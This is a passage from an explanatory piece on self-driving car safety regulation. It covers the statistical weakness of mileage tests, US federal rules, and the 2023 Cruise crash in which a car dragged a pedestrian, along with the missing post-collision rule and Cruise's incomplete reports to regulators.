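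The mileage is a weak test by itself. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with twice that crash rate would still have a 68% chance. Screening out unsafe cars therefore depends almost entirely on how well the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can judge the safety case. Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

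US federal law does not require a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes, the most serious within five days. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme with independent assessments of companies' safety processes, but companies that didn't join would have faced no new test before launch.

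### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

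Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise the technical causes of the crash, found that the pedestrian's lower legs had been visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

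Pulling over is normally a safety measure, so a hazard analysis should have asked when it could do harm. This question belongs under ISO 21448, because the main problem lay in the design. The missing rule has the same form as the one for school buses:

always (stopped after a collision → (speed < 0.1 m/s until (nobody is under or against the vehicle)))

Many of the search methods described earlier would have missed this failure, because they end each run at the first collision. Even if the simulation had continued, the dragging would not have lowered the robustness, because the smallest gap would already have reached zero at impact. A specification that counted only collisions the car had caused might have discarded the run, since the human driver hit the woman first. To find the failure, engineers would have had to simulate what happens after an impact and include a person who could end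 up under the car.

Both published frameworks have a category that includes this hazard. Waymo's requirement to obey the law extends to what the car does after a collision (Favarò et al., 2023), and Aurora's "resilient" claim covers unavoidable events. But Cruise also had a safety process, and having a category for a hazard doesn't show that anyone tested for it.

Average crash rates would probably not have revealed the fault either. When Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a crash involving serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. A car with this fault and no others could have had fewer than half as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers. Even at one crash every 10 million miles, 50,000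 miles of testing would have had only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the fault.

### What Cruise withheld

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The day after the crash, its staff played a video of the whole event in meetings with several regulators. The California DMV said it was not shown the part where the car pulled over. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had not described the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

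The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

If a safety case had been mandatory, the DMV could have checked it for a rule about moving after a collision, but an assessor would have noticed that the rule was missing only if they thought to look for it. The UN rules also require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, which helps investigators only if they can get the recordings. Cruise had a complete recording from the start, so the regulators needed either direct access to it or for Cruise to tell them what it showed. Of Aurora's five claims, the claim that the company is trustworthy is the hardest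 to support with simulations. An auditor could test it by comparing a sample of the company's crash reports with the raw recordings.
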